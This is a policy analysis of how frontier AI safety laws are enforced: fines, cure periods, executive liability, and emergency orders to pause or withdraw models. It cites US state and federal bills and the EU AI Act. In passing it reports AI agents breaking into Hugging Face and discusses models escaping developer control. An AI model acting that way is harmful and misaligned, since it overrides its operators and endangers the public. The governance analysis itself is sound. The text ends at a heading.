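Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion a year trains a model using $1 billion worth of computing, then skips a 30-day safety test. Releasing the model a month early brings in an extra $600 million, or $20 million a day. These figures are illustrative. The table treats the skipped test as a single first violation lasting 30 days and assumes that each penalty applies to it. The penalties in the three state laws would apply only if the developer's own safety framework had promised the test.

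| Instrument | Penalty | Amount in the example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Up to $1 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York | Up to $1 million | Enacted |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1.5 billion | In force |
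| FRONTIER Act, July text | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order | Up to $30 million | House bill |
| S.2938 | At least $1 million per day | At least $30 million | Senate bill |
| S.5061 | At least $100,000 per day | At least $3 million | Senate bill |
| California SB 1047 | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for later violations | Up to $100 million, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | Vetoed in 2024 |

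California's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), bases the fine on the severity of the violation, up to a maximum. The developer in the example earns that maximum in 72 minutes, so the fine could not deter it even if detection were certain. New York's clause, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, would not deter it any better. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois penalties mirror New York's.

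A fine of $1 million a day comes to $30 million over 30 days, or 5% of the gain. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says S.2938's daily fine would hurt even the largest companies. Over a full year, the fine would total $365 million, about 0.7% of this developer's turnover. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could impose more, but it gives no guidance on how much.

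Of the eight, only the EU's maximum exceeds the developer's $600 million gain. That maximum, $1.5 billion in this example, deters the developer if the chance of detection is above 40% (600 ÷ 1,500). But regulators rarely impose the maximum. Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, about 1.1% of Meta's turnover for the previous year, although EU law allowed 4%. If the Commission used a similar share of its maximum for AI models, the fine in the example would be about $420 million, and skipping the test would be profitable even if detection were certain.

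Delay weakens the fine further. If the developer pays the full $1.5 billion three years later and discounts future money at 15% a year, the fine is worth about $990 million at the time of the decision. The chance of detection then has to exceed 61% for the fine to deter.

Low maximum fines can still deter violations that benefit a company very little. If skipping a quarterly summary saves $50,000 in staff time, a $1 million fine deters it whenever the chance of detection exceeds 5%. Most duties under SB 53 are disclosure duties of this kind. But a $1 million fine is too small when a truthful document would delay a release or drive away customers.

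The state penalties were once larger. SB 53's maximum was $10 million before the legislature cut it, according to the California State Assembly analysis. New York's original clause, in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even those amounts would not have deterred the developer in the example.

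### Tying the fine to turnover, compute or gain

A fine set as a percentage of turnover grows with the company, and a regulator can calculate it from the company's accounts. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains that the EU's maximum fine of 3% applies to the turnover of the whole group. Alphabet took in about $350 billion in 2024, so the maximum for its AI subsidiary, Google DeepMind, would have been about $10.5 billion, while a fine based on the subsidiary's own sales could have been very small.

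But turnover is a poor measure of what a violation is worth to a young company. The European Commission's *Article 101* bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. If a developer's sales grew from $10 billion last year to $30 billion this year, its maximum fine would be $300 million, or 1% of current sales. A laboratory with billions in investment but no product has no turnover, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, the same as for any provider with turnover below €500 million.

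California's vetoed SB 1047 based its maximum penalties on the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, even a laboratory with no sales could therefore have faced a penalty. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 69 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, which costs about $174 million at $2.50 an hour. The maximum penalty for a first violation, 10% of that cost, would have been about $17 million. For a model trained with twenty times as much compute, it would have been about $350 million.

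A drafter could also base the fine on the gain. New York recently raised its maximum fines for corporate crimes, which had not changed since 1965, as the New York State Senate's *Myrie Bill Increasing Corporate Penalties Signed Into Law* explains. The maximum for a felony rose from $10,000 to $80,000, but a court may instead impose up to three times what the company gained. That alternative never needs updating for inflation. The largest fine it allows would be $1.8 billion in the example, and would deter any violation with a detection chance above one third, however large the gain. The law covers criminal convictions, so it does not apply to violations of the RAISE Act.

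It is hard to prove how much a developer gained by skipping a test and releasing a model early. The developer would say that customers would have bought the model a month later anyway, so the early release brought in little extra. The regulator would have to show how many of them would have gone to a competitor. A law could avoid much of this argument by presuming that the gain equals the model's revenue during the days the test would have taken, unless the developer proves a lower figure.

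However a fine is calculated, a developer could try to avoid paying it by releasing models through a subsidiary with few assets. SB 1047 would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and this would obstruct collection of the penalty. The FRONTIER Act makes emergency orders binding on affiliates, but its clauses on other fines mention only the developer.

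### How many violations

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty per violation but does not say how to count violations. Suppose a developer's framework promises five tests for each of four models and the developer runs none of them. That could count as one failure to follow the framework, four failures or twenty, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million, $4 million or $20 million.

California courts have sometimes counted a very large number of violations in a single case. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, but the count came to about 240,000 because it included individual pieces of marketing. An attorney general might try to count a false safety report as a separate violation for each person who received it. But because the maximum is $1 million per violation,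 a court would probably count the report once.

New York and Illinois also leave open what makes a violation "subsequent". If a developer omits four required reports in a year, the maximum penalty is $10 million if every omission after the first counts as subsequent, but $4 million if the higher amount applies only after a court has penalised an earlier violation.

The FRONTIER Act's main penalty clauses, in the July text on Rep. Trahan's website, count each day a violation continues as a separate violation. This works well against concealment because the total fine grows while the developer hides the incident, which partly makes up for the low chance of early detection. If a developer had to report a theft of model weights by 4 March and reported it on 20 September, 200 days late, it could owe $200 million. Under SB 53 the maximum would be $1 million, and only if the theft had led to an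 injury.

The number of days in violation is less clear when a developer skips a test. The developer could argue that the violation ended on the day of release, since a pre-release test was no longer possible. The government could argue that it continued for as long as the developer offered the model without the test. If the model stayed on sale for 600 days, the government's reading would bring the maximum fine to $600 million, equal to the gain in the example. The bill could settle this by imposing the fine for each day a developer offers a model without a test that the developer's framework requires.

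The bill's penalties for very large developers also seem to contain a numbering error. The list of provisions whose violation leads to a fine includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, but omits subsection (l), which requires developers to keep records. A developer that destroyed a verifier's unredacted report might therefore not be fined under that clause. No provision on the list plainly requires developers to carry out the verifier's recommendations either, so a developer that answered every report on time but changed nothing might also avoid a fine.

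### Cure periods

A cure period gives a violator time to comply and avoid a penalty. The penalty clauses in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have none. The FRONTIER Act normally offers a chance to cure before an emergency order, but not before a fine.

Warner's S.5061, now before the U.S. Congress, has a strict cure period. If a provider releases a model without giving the NSA access, the Attorney General must notify the provider and allow it seven days to comply before suing. To comply, the provider must withdraw the model from the market and give the NSA access to it. It would presumably then have to wait 21 days before offering the model again.

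At $20 million a day in sales, those 21 days would cost the provider $420 million. The minimum fine for keeping the model on the market for a whole year is $36.5 million, so ignoring the notice is cheaper unless the provider expects a court to go far above the minimum. A provider that cures the violation apparently owes no fine, so it keeps what it earned before the notice and has only moved the 21-day wait from before the release to after it. The clause's main deterrent is that withdrawing a product customers already depend on would hurt the provider more than delaying its release.

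The developer of an open-weight model could not cure a violation, because it cannot withdraw copies that other people hold. But S.5061's fine accrues only while a model "controlled by that person" is available, and a developer could argue that it gave up control by publishing the weights. An open-weight release might therefore lead to the smallest fine, even though it is the hardest to reverse.

S.5061's fine also continues until the provider has obtained the NSA's security guidance, and the bill sets no deadline for the NSA to issue it. Suppose a provider gives access on 2 March and releases its model on 22 March, one day before the required 21 days have passed. If the guidance arrives on 1 May, the model will have been out for 40 days, and the minimum fine will be $4 million. A provider that gave access on 1 March would owe nothing for the same release, even if its guidance also arrived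 in May. The bill should stop the fine 21 days after the provider gives access. The minimum fine in the example would then be $100,000, for one day.

Cure periods, which give companies time to fix a violation before they are penalized, are better suited to late or incomplete documents, because the public mainly wants the document. Until 2023, California's consumer privacy law gave companies 30 days after a notice to fix a violation. The cosmetics retailer Sephora did not fix its alleged violations in that time and paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle the case. An AI law could allow a developer one cure period per duty in any two years, so that it could not routinely put off complying until it received a notice.

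### Personal and criminal liability

A company's shareholders bear the cost of a fine, though they may have known nothing about the violation. The executive who decided to skip the test may have received a bonus for an early release and left before the company was fined. Personal liability gives the people who make that decision a stronger reason to comply.

The FRONTIER Act imposes criminal penalties only for violating emergency orders. Anyone who willfully violates one, or willfully directs or induces a violation, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to ten years in prison, or both. The threat of prison matters because the civil fine may be too small to deter violations. A developer earning $20 million a day from a suspended model would still make money by disobeying the order and paying a civil fine of $10 million a day.

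The bill imposes only civil penalties on the developer for skipping a test or publishing a false report. A separate federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about something material, punishable by up to five years in prison. That law would cover a false report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but not necessarily a false statement on the developer's website. A draft of SB 1047 on LegiPlex would have expanded the crime of perjury, which carries a prison sentence in California.

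Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American public company have had to certify its financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to twenty if the false certification was willful. An AI law could similarly require a developer's chief executive to certify that the company tested the released version as its report describes. The executive would then have good reason to ask for the test logs before signing.

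Volkswagen's diesel fraud shows that prosecutors can convict individuals, though not always the most senior ones. Volkswagen paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine in the United States, and in 2017 a judge sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had helped deceive regulators, to seven years in prison. James Liang, an engineer, received 40 months. A law that punishes whoever signed a test report could likewise fall hardest on engineers. It could also make capable people refuse safety jobs, especially if an honest misjudgement could lead to prosecution. Limiting criminal liability to senior officers who knowingly lie or order a violation would reduce both problems.

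### Contracts, reputation and lawsuits

Governments can refuse to buy from companies that break the law. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the EPA barred BP from new federal contracts from November 2012 to March 2014. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, so losing one could cost far more than a fine under SB 53. The threat is weakest when an agency depends on a developer's models and has no good substitute. States could also refuse to buy, even under the FRONTIER Act, because it would let them set rules for their own purchases.

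A developer that breaks the rules can also lose customers. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists loss of goodwill among the risks of violating SB 53. Research on other industries suggests that reputational damage depends on who is harmed. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that companies caught misstating their accounts lost more than seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found almost no reputational loss for companies that broke environmental rules. Investors stop trusting a company that lies to them, but pollution often harms people who are not the company's customers.

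Catastrophic AI risks resemble pollution in that a developer's customers may care little about them. A hospital that buys a model to summarise records may care a lot about its accuracy but very little about whether it could help a stranger make a weapon. A developer caught falsifying a safety report might lose more, because customers would wonder what else it had falsified.

Lawsuits by victims can add to the cost of a violation once harm has occurred. New York and Illinois expressly bar private individuals from suing over violations of their AI acts. California's law has no such express bar and lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover attorney's fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. Victims can still bring ordinary negligence claims. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* preserves remedies under existing law, and the FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws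 in place. In a negligence case, a skipped test would be useful evidence that the developer had been careless.

Damages can far exceed any fine in the table, and the threat of them does not depend on a regulator's budget. But victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic may never learn which model the attacker used. A developer also cannot pay damages that exceed its assets. If a catastrophe would cause $500 billion of harm, a developer worth $50 billion has an incentive to take only as much care as it would to avoid a $50 billion loss. Shavell has long used this argument to explain why some dangers need safety rules as well as liability. A fine for skipping a test applies before anyone is hurt, when the developer can still afford to pay it.

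### Objections to large fines

Large fines may make companies less candid. An engineer who knows that a frank memo could support a $1.5 billion fine may not write it, and a developer that discovers its own mistake may keep quiet. California and Illinois, like the FRONTIER Act, protect honest errors to some extent by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith from their bans on false statements.

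The EPA goes further and generally waives the punitive part of the penalty if a company finds a violation through its own audit, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule. Under this policy, a developer that confessed to the skipped test would pay back its $600 million gain, while one that hid it would risk paying $1.5 billion. Confessing would be cheaper only if the chance of detection were above 40%. If the chance were lower, the regulator would have to let developers keep part of the gain to get them to confess, which would make breaking the rule profitable again, so leniency works best alongside good checks.

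Fining developers for breaking their own safety frameworks can also discourage them from promising tests, because each promise is another they can be fined for breaking. Under SB 53, a cautious lawyer would advise replacing "we will test every model for biological risk" with "we may test models where appropriate". Larger fines would give developers more reason to follow this advice. The law should set minimum contents for the framework, as the FRONTIER Act would, so that developers cannot reduce their risk of being fined by promising less.

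Critics also argue that heavy penalties protect large companies from competition. This is a fair objection to S.2938, because the version before the U.S. Congress sets the same minimum daily penalty for every developer of an advanced system. A start-up with $80 million in yearly revenue would owe all of it after 80 days. The EU's €15 million alternative to a percentage-based fine can also be more than a small provider is able to pay. For other violations, the AI Act limits fines on small companies to the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, but Article 101 has no such limit. Article 101 does require the Commission to consider proportionality, and the Court of Justice can reduce or increase a fine.

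The main penalties in the state laws apply only to large frontier developers. SB 53's penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, so they could ignore their reporting duties without risking its fine. A fine set as a percentage of turnover, with no fixed minimum, would cover smaller developers without threatening to close them down, although it would hardly affect a developer with no sales.

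The complaint that fines punish paperwork errors is strongest where a law sets a minimum fine. A court applying S.2938 could not impose less than $1 million for handing over a document a day late, however trivial the reason. The FRONTIER Act sets only maximums for its main violations, but the maximum is the same for a release report that omits a supported language as for a failure to hire an auditor. It also lists no factors for choosing an amount. Its separate penalty for failing to register is a flat $10,000 a day. Illinois charges up to $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement.

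Congress could set fines of thousands of dollars a day for late or incomplete forms, and fines that are a multiple of the developer's gain for releasing an untested model. A false report should carry the higher fine, even though it is also paperwork, because a developer can use one to hide a failed test.

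## Ordering a developer to fix, pause or withdraw a model

A fine comes after a violation, and the model keeps running while the case proceeds. Suppose tests show that a model on sale adds a 2% chance of catastrophe every month. If the authorities need two years to bring a case and collect a fine, the chance of a catastrophe before then is about 38% (1 − 0.98^24). An order that stops the model within three days cuts the chance to about 0.2%.

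There may also be no violation to fine. A developer that ran every required test and published every report has broken no rule, however alarming the results. If the law exempts existing models, the developer of an old one may never have had to test it. A power to stop a model can cover both cases if it depends on the danger the model poses now. The exemption still makes this power harder to use, because officials need evidence of danger and nobody has to test an exempt model. They would have to rely on incident reports, whistleblowers or their own tests.

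### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already caused a developer to withdraw frontier models, without any law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, Lutnick demanded that the company cut off access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, in the United States or abroad. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that it is difficult to restrict use by nationality alone. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping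 US Order* (2026).

Anthropic called the letter an "export controls directive". The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined its legal basis. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding. LBC reported that the company also said applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) found critics of the order among both supporters and opponents of AI regulation.

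The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. But the public never saw the government's evidence, and outsiders could not tell what Anthropic had to do to get its models back on sale. A law on such orders can require the government to disclose its evidence and state what the developer must do to resume sales.

### The EU: requests backed by fines

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may "request" that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request. The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall are written for AI systems, but they are a rough guide to what the terms mean for models. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, while recall takes back or disables what customers already have.

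The Commission would usually start by demanding documents or evaluating the model. It may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. Otherwise it can request a measure, but it must first give the provider at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

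Under the article, the Commission can request mitigation only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, withdrawal is a harsher measure but has to meet only the general requirement that a request be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the principle of proportionality in EU law would stop the Commission from demanding withdrawal where a better filter would be enough.

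Article 93 does not make withdrawal depend on a breach, which may also help with older models. A provider with a grace period until August 2027 does not yet have to meet the testing duties, so the Commission can hardly request compliance with them. The Commission could argue that it may still withdraw a dangerous model during the grace period, and the provider could reply that the enforcement powers apply only once the duties do. Lawmakers should have settled this in the Act, because a model in its grace period may never have been properly tested.

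A provider that refuses to withdraw a model faces a fine but no daily penalty. For the developer in the earlier example, which earned $20 million a day from its model, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. If a quarter of the model's sales were in the EU, that would equal 300 days of EU sales, which is enough to make most providers obey. A bigger weakness is that the order covers only the EU market, so someone outside Europe could still use the model to design a virus that spreads to Europe.

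### The FRONTIER Act: emergency orders

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, posted on Rep. Trahan's website, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power would apply to any frontier developer, including one too small to need a safety framework, and to any of its frontier models, whatever their release date.

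The Secretary must begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of the risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the risk is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. Both orders must state what the developer has to stop, by when, and what would end the order.

If the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March 2028, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, which would be 10 April at the latest. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days, on 15 April. A final order issued that day would last 90 days, until 14 July. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal.

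At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. The bill does not define "adequate", and the Secretary may pick the hearing officer. No court can review the provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The developer in the example could therefore lose 45 days of sales, worth $900 million, before a judge looked at the evidence.

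After that, the developer can sue in the federal district court for the District of Columbia, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. The burden then shifts to the developer, because the court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The deadlines also bind the Secretary, perhaps too tightly. A final order is valid only if a provisional order is still in effect when the Secretary issues it, and the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the department finished its finding on 16 April in the example, it would have lost the power to stop the model unless new evidence turned up. Congress could allow one short extension when the developer has delayed the work.

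An order can shut a model down completely, or it can apply only to particular users, uses or channels, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. The Secretary could, for instance, suspend a model's ability to operate computers and leave the chatbot running. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and any model developed later that learns substantially from the original's outputs. It would therefore cover a distilled student model, even though that model would fall below the bill's compute threshold.

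The order would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knows about the order and works with the developer on the suspended activity. That should include a cloud company that sells the model. In June, Anthropic had to ask Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access.

According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, these orders are the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not prevent another letter like the one in June, because it covers only actions based at least substantially on such a risk, and Lutnick's letter cited national security. An official who wanted to avoid the hearing and the deadlines could do the same.

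### Anthropic's draft: the government asks a judge

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with a proposal OpenAI made eight days earlier, in which the evaluator could not block a release. Anthropic's framework, published with the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

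A confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October shows how Anthropic would limit the government's power to block models. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. They would look for models capable of causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. An evaluator that found such a model would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the department. The department would then present the evidence to a federal judge in the District of Columbia, who would decide whether to stop the release.

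A weakness of Anthropic's draft is that the 72 hours start only when the assessment ends. If an evaluator found the danger two weeks into a six-week assessment, it could wait another 31 days before reporting it. The FRONTIER Act's equivalent duty on verifiers is better because it runs from the moment they determine that the risk is imminent. Anthropic's draft could require a report within 72 hours of the finding, even if the rest of the assessment is unfinished.

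Under the draft, no other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* concludes that this would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model. As reported, the restriction is broader than the FRONTIER Act's because it applies whatever the reason for the suspension. It would stop an agency from using another law to get around the judge, but it could also leave the government unable to stop a model if Commerce refused to act.

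### Whether "imminent" comes too late

A verifier might find that a model's safeguards fail on 5% of disguised requests for help with a biological weapon. Nobody knows of anyone planning an attack, and the developer says it will fix the problem in the next version, due in four months. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the verifier could recommend an earlier fix, but the bill does not clearly require the developer to make it. An emergency order would depend on whether the risk was imminent.

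The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this covers a model on sale with weak safeguards even if an attack is a year away, because only the risk has to be present or impending, not the harm. The developer would answer that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court could accept either argument.

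Drug law has a clearer definition. The Secretary of Health can suspend a drug immediately if it poses an "imminent hazard", and under the FDA's regulation such a hazard can exist at any point in a chain of events that may end in injury. In 1977 the Secretary used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. Congress could remove most of the doubt about what counts as imminent by using the regulation's wording for AI.

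The revision of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan summarised in November adds corrective orders, which the government could issue without an emergency. In the example, it could order the developer to fix the safeguards without proving that an attack was close. The final text should give each order a deadline and a test that the fix has to pass, or a developer could comply by changing very little.

*Congress moves at tech pace* makes the broader criticism that under the July bill, "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face killed nobody and did nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so an emergency order would have had to rest on what such agents might do next. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill, introduced after the break-in, that would let the Department of Homeland Security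 shut down systems "capable of causing" catastrophic harm. That test is much easier to meet and may be too easy. Many frontier models could contribute to a catastrophe if someone removed their safeguards, so the department could shut down almost any of them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), went further than the company's October draft and set out five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that they would let the government block an internal training run as well as a release, through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. A qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. Parekh reads this as close to a licence to train, which the government could refuse even without an imminent risk.

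Stopping a training run is cheaper than withdrawing a model that customers already use. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can resume where they left off. If a run used 32,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, a 30-day pause would waste about $58 million of computing, or less if the developer used the chips for something else. The developer would also release the model a month later, but no customer would lose a service. According to Parekh, OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training of its most capable models in September.

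Knowing when to stop a training run is harder because the finished model does not exist yet. An agency could require tests at fixed points, such as halfway through the planned compute, and stop the run if the model had passed a danger threshold and the safeguards were not ready. But some abilities appear only with later training or new tools, so these tests could still miss a danger.

### Who decides how much danger is enough

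Both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would have Congress set the level of harm. Fixed figures keep officials from blocking a model for political reasons. But TechSpot mocks Anthropic's threshold for implying that 49 deaths or $999 million in damage would not be a problem. A more serious objection is that the FRONTIER Act counts each incident separately. If criminals used a model for 40 cyberattacks that each did $100 million in damage, the total would be $4 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold.

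Applying the figures also requires a lot of judgement. If a test shows that a model outperforms most virologists at correcting laboratory protocols, somebody still has to decide whether that amounts to a material risk of 50 deaths. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator that the developer may be paying would make the initial decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would make it. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but can overrule this official, who is more likely to have the expertise.

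The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order to fix, pause or withdraw a model, but only if the Secretary has published methods for making one. A Secretary who publishes no methods can therefore issue a final order without an assessment. Congress could close this gap by requiring the Secretary to publish methods within a year.

Amodei's approach would have an agency set thresholds for capability instead of harm. An agency can measure capability directly and update the thresholds as models change. But the agency would then decide how dangerous a model has to be before the government may stop it, and many in Congress will want to keep that decision. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models, but were still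 discussing how much power the government should have.

### Agency or judge

Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, objected to Warner's September bill because it would let an agency, rather than a judge, block a model. The June letter lends his objection some support, because a single cabinet member used it to take two products off the market without publishing the evidence. A judge has to give reasons and has no stake in promoting a model or punishing a company.

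Courts can act quickly, although the usual objection to relying on them is that they are slow. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and it can last 14 days before the judge has to extend it. Agencies can be slow too. The Consumer Product Safety Commission began a case against Amazon in July 2021 over dangerous products, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors, and issued its final order in January 2025. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019 without asking a judge, but not until three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people.

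A better argument for letting an agency act before a judge rules is that wrongly suspending a safe model may cost less than leaving a dangerous one on sale. Suppose the evidence that a model is dangerous has a 30% chance of being right, a judge would need 14 days to weigh it, and a suspension would cost $20 million a day in lost sales. If the model is dangerous, it adds a 0.1% chance per day of a $100 billion catastrophe, or $100 million a day in expected harm. Leaving it on sale for the 14 days would cost $420 million on average (0.3 × 14 × $100 million), while the sales lost by suspending a safe model would cost $196 million on average (0.7 × 14 × $20 million), so the agency should act first. If the daily chance of catastrophe were only 0.02%, leaving the model on sale would cost $84 million on average, and the agency should wait for the judge.

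A law could let the agency suspend a model immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within, say, 14 days. The Senate draft would instead leave it to the company to challenge the government's decision in federal court. The FRONTIER Act would too, but the company would have to wait for a final order before suing. Congress could remove that wait and keep the Secretary's power to act quickly.

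### Customers who depend on the model

The June withdrawal disrupted security companies that were using the models to defend against attacks, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes their frustration. An order meant to reduce cyber risk can temporarily increase it if defenders lose their tools before attackers do.

Officials can limit the disruption an order causes by restricting only the dangerous use. If a model is dangerous because it helps with virology, the developer could block that subject for most users and leave the model's other uses available. An order can also give customers time to switch. In the phenformin case, the government gave doctors 90 days to move patients to other treatments. Most customers of an AI model may need only a week to move to its predecessor, if the developer still runs the older model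 and it doesn't have the same fault. A hospital that has validated its software on one model may need longer, and the order could let it keep using that model under supervision.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026) advises companies to review how deeply they have built a model into their tools and how they would keep operating without it. Orders under the FRONTIER Act must include a timeline for compliance, so the Secretary could stagger the deadlines. But when the danger is severe and the developer cannot separate it from ordinary use, some customers will have to lose the service immediately.

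### Internal use after a withdrawal

An order under Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a model concerns its availability on the market, so it does not stop the developer from using the model internally. The company still has the weights and can run thousands of copies to write code or train the next model. Withdrawal may therefore barely reduce the risk that the model escapes human control. The Commission could try to cover internal risks by requesting mitigation, since the duty to reduce systemic risks extends to those that arise in development.

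The FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use and development. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the bill's sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), sought to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Such rules would apply before anything went wrong, whereas an emergency order can be issued only once there is evidence of danger.

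An order could cut a model off from the internet, keep it away from the developer's own research computers, or limit how many copies run at once. It should not ban all internal use, because the developer has to run the model to find the fault and test a fix. The bill lets an order cover particular purposes, so an order can permit this work while restricting other uses. Customers would notice if a withdrawn model came back on sale, but nobody outside the company would see a forbidden internal run, so officials would need someone inside to check compliance, such as an embedded evaluator with access to the logs.

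### Copies that nobody can recall

No order can recover weights that a developer has already published, and the FRONTIER Act's orders would not bind a private individual who had already downloaded and fine-tuned them.

The order can still make the developer take down its download page, stop serving the model and withhold improved versions. It might also apply to a hosting site that works with the developer, though probably not to one that only holds a copy. Removing a model from the main sites has some effect because large models are hard to run. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 405 gigabytes, which requires at least six H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people who use a model of that size rent access to it, so removing the hosted versions would stop many casual users. It would not stop a well-funded criminal group, and a copy hosted abroad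 would stay online.

The government can at least make harm from the remaining copies less likely. If a model is good at finding software flaws, agencies and companies can run it themselves and fix the flaws it finds. If it helps with biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders more strictly. An emergency order would not require any of this, but defenders could learn what to expect from the evidence behind the order, if the government shared it.

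An order is fully effective against an open-weight model only if it comes before release. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment to include making a model available for copying, so the Secretary could stop a planned release if the risk qualified as imminent. The Secretary would have to know about the danger in time, but the bill lets a developer publish its transparency report on the same day as the weights.

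## Choosing the enforcer and giving it the means to act

In the EU, the European Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office. California and New York each divide the work between two offices. Under California's SB 53, incident reports go to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, which mostly deals with earthquakes and wildfires. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. New York's amended RAISE Act gives oversight to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and leaves lawsuits to the attorney general. The federal bills would create a new office in the Commerce Department or give a role to the NSA.

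### Five possible enforcers

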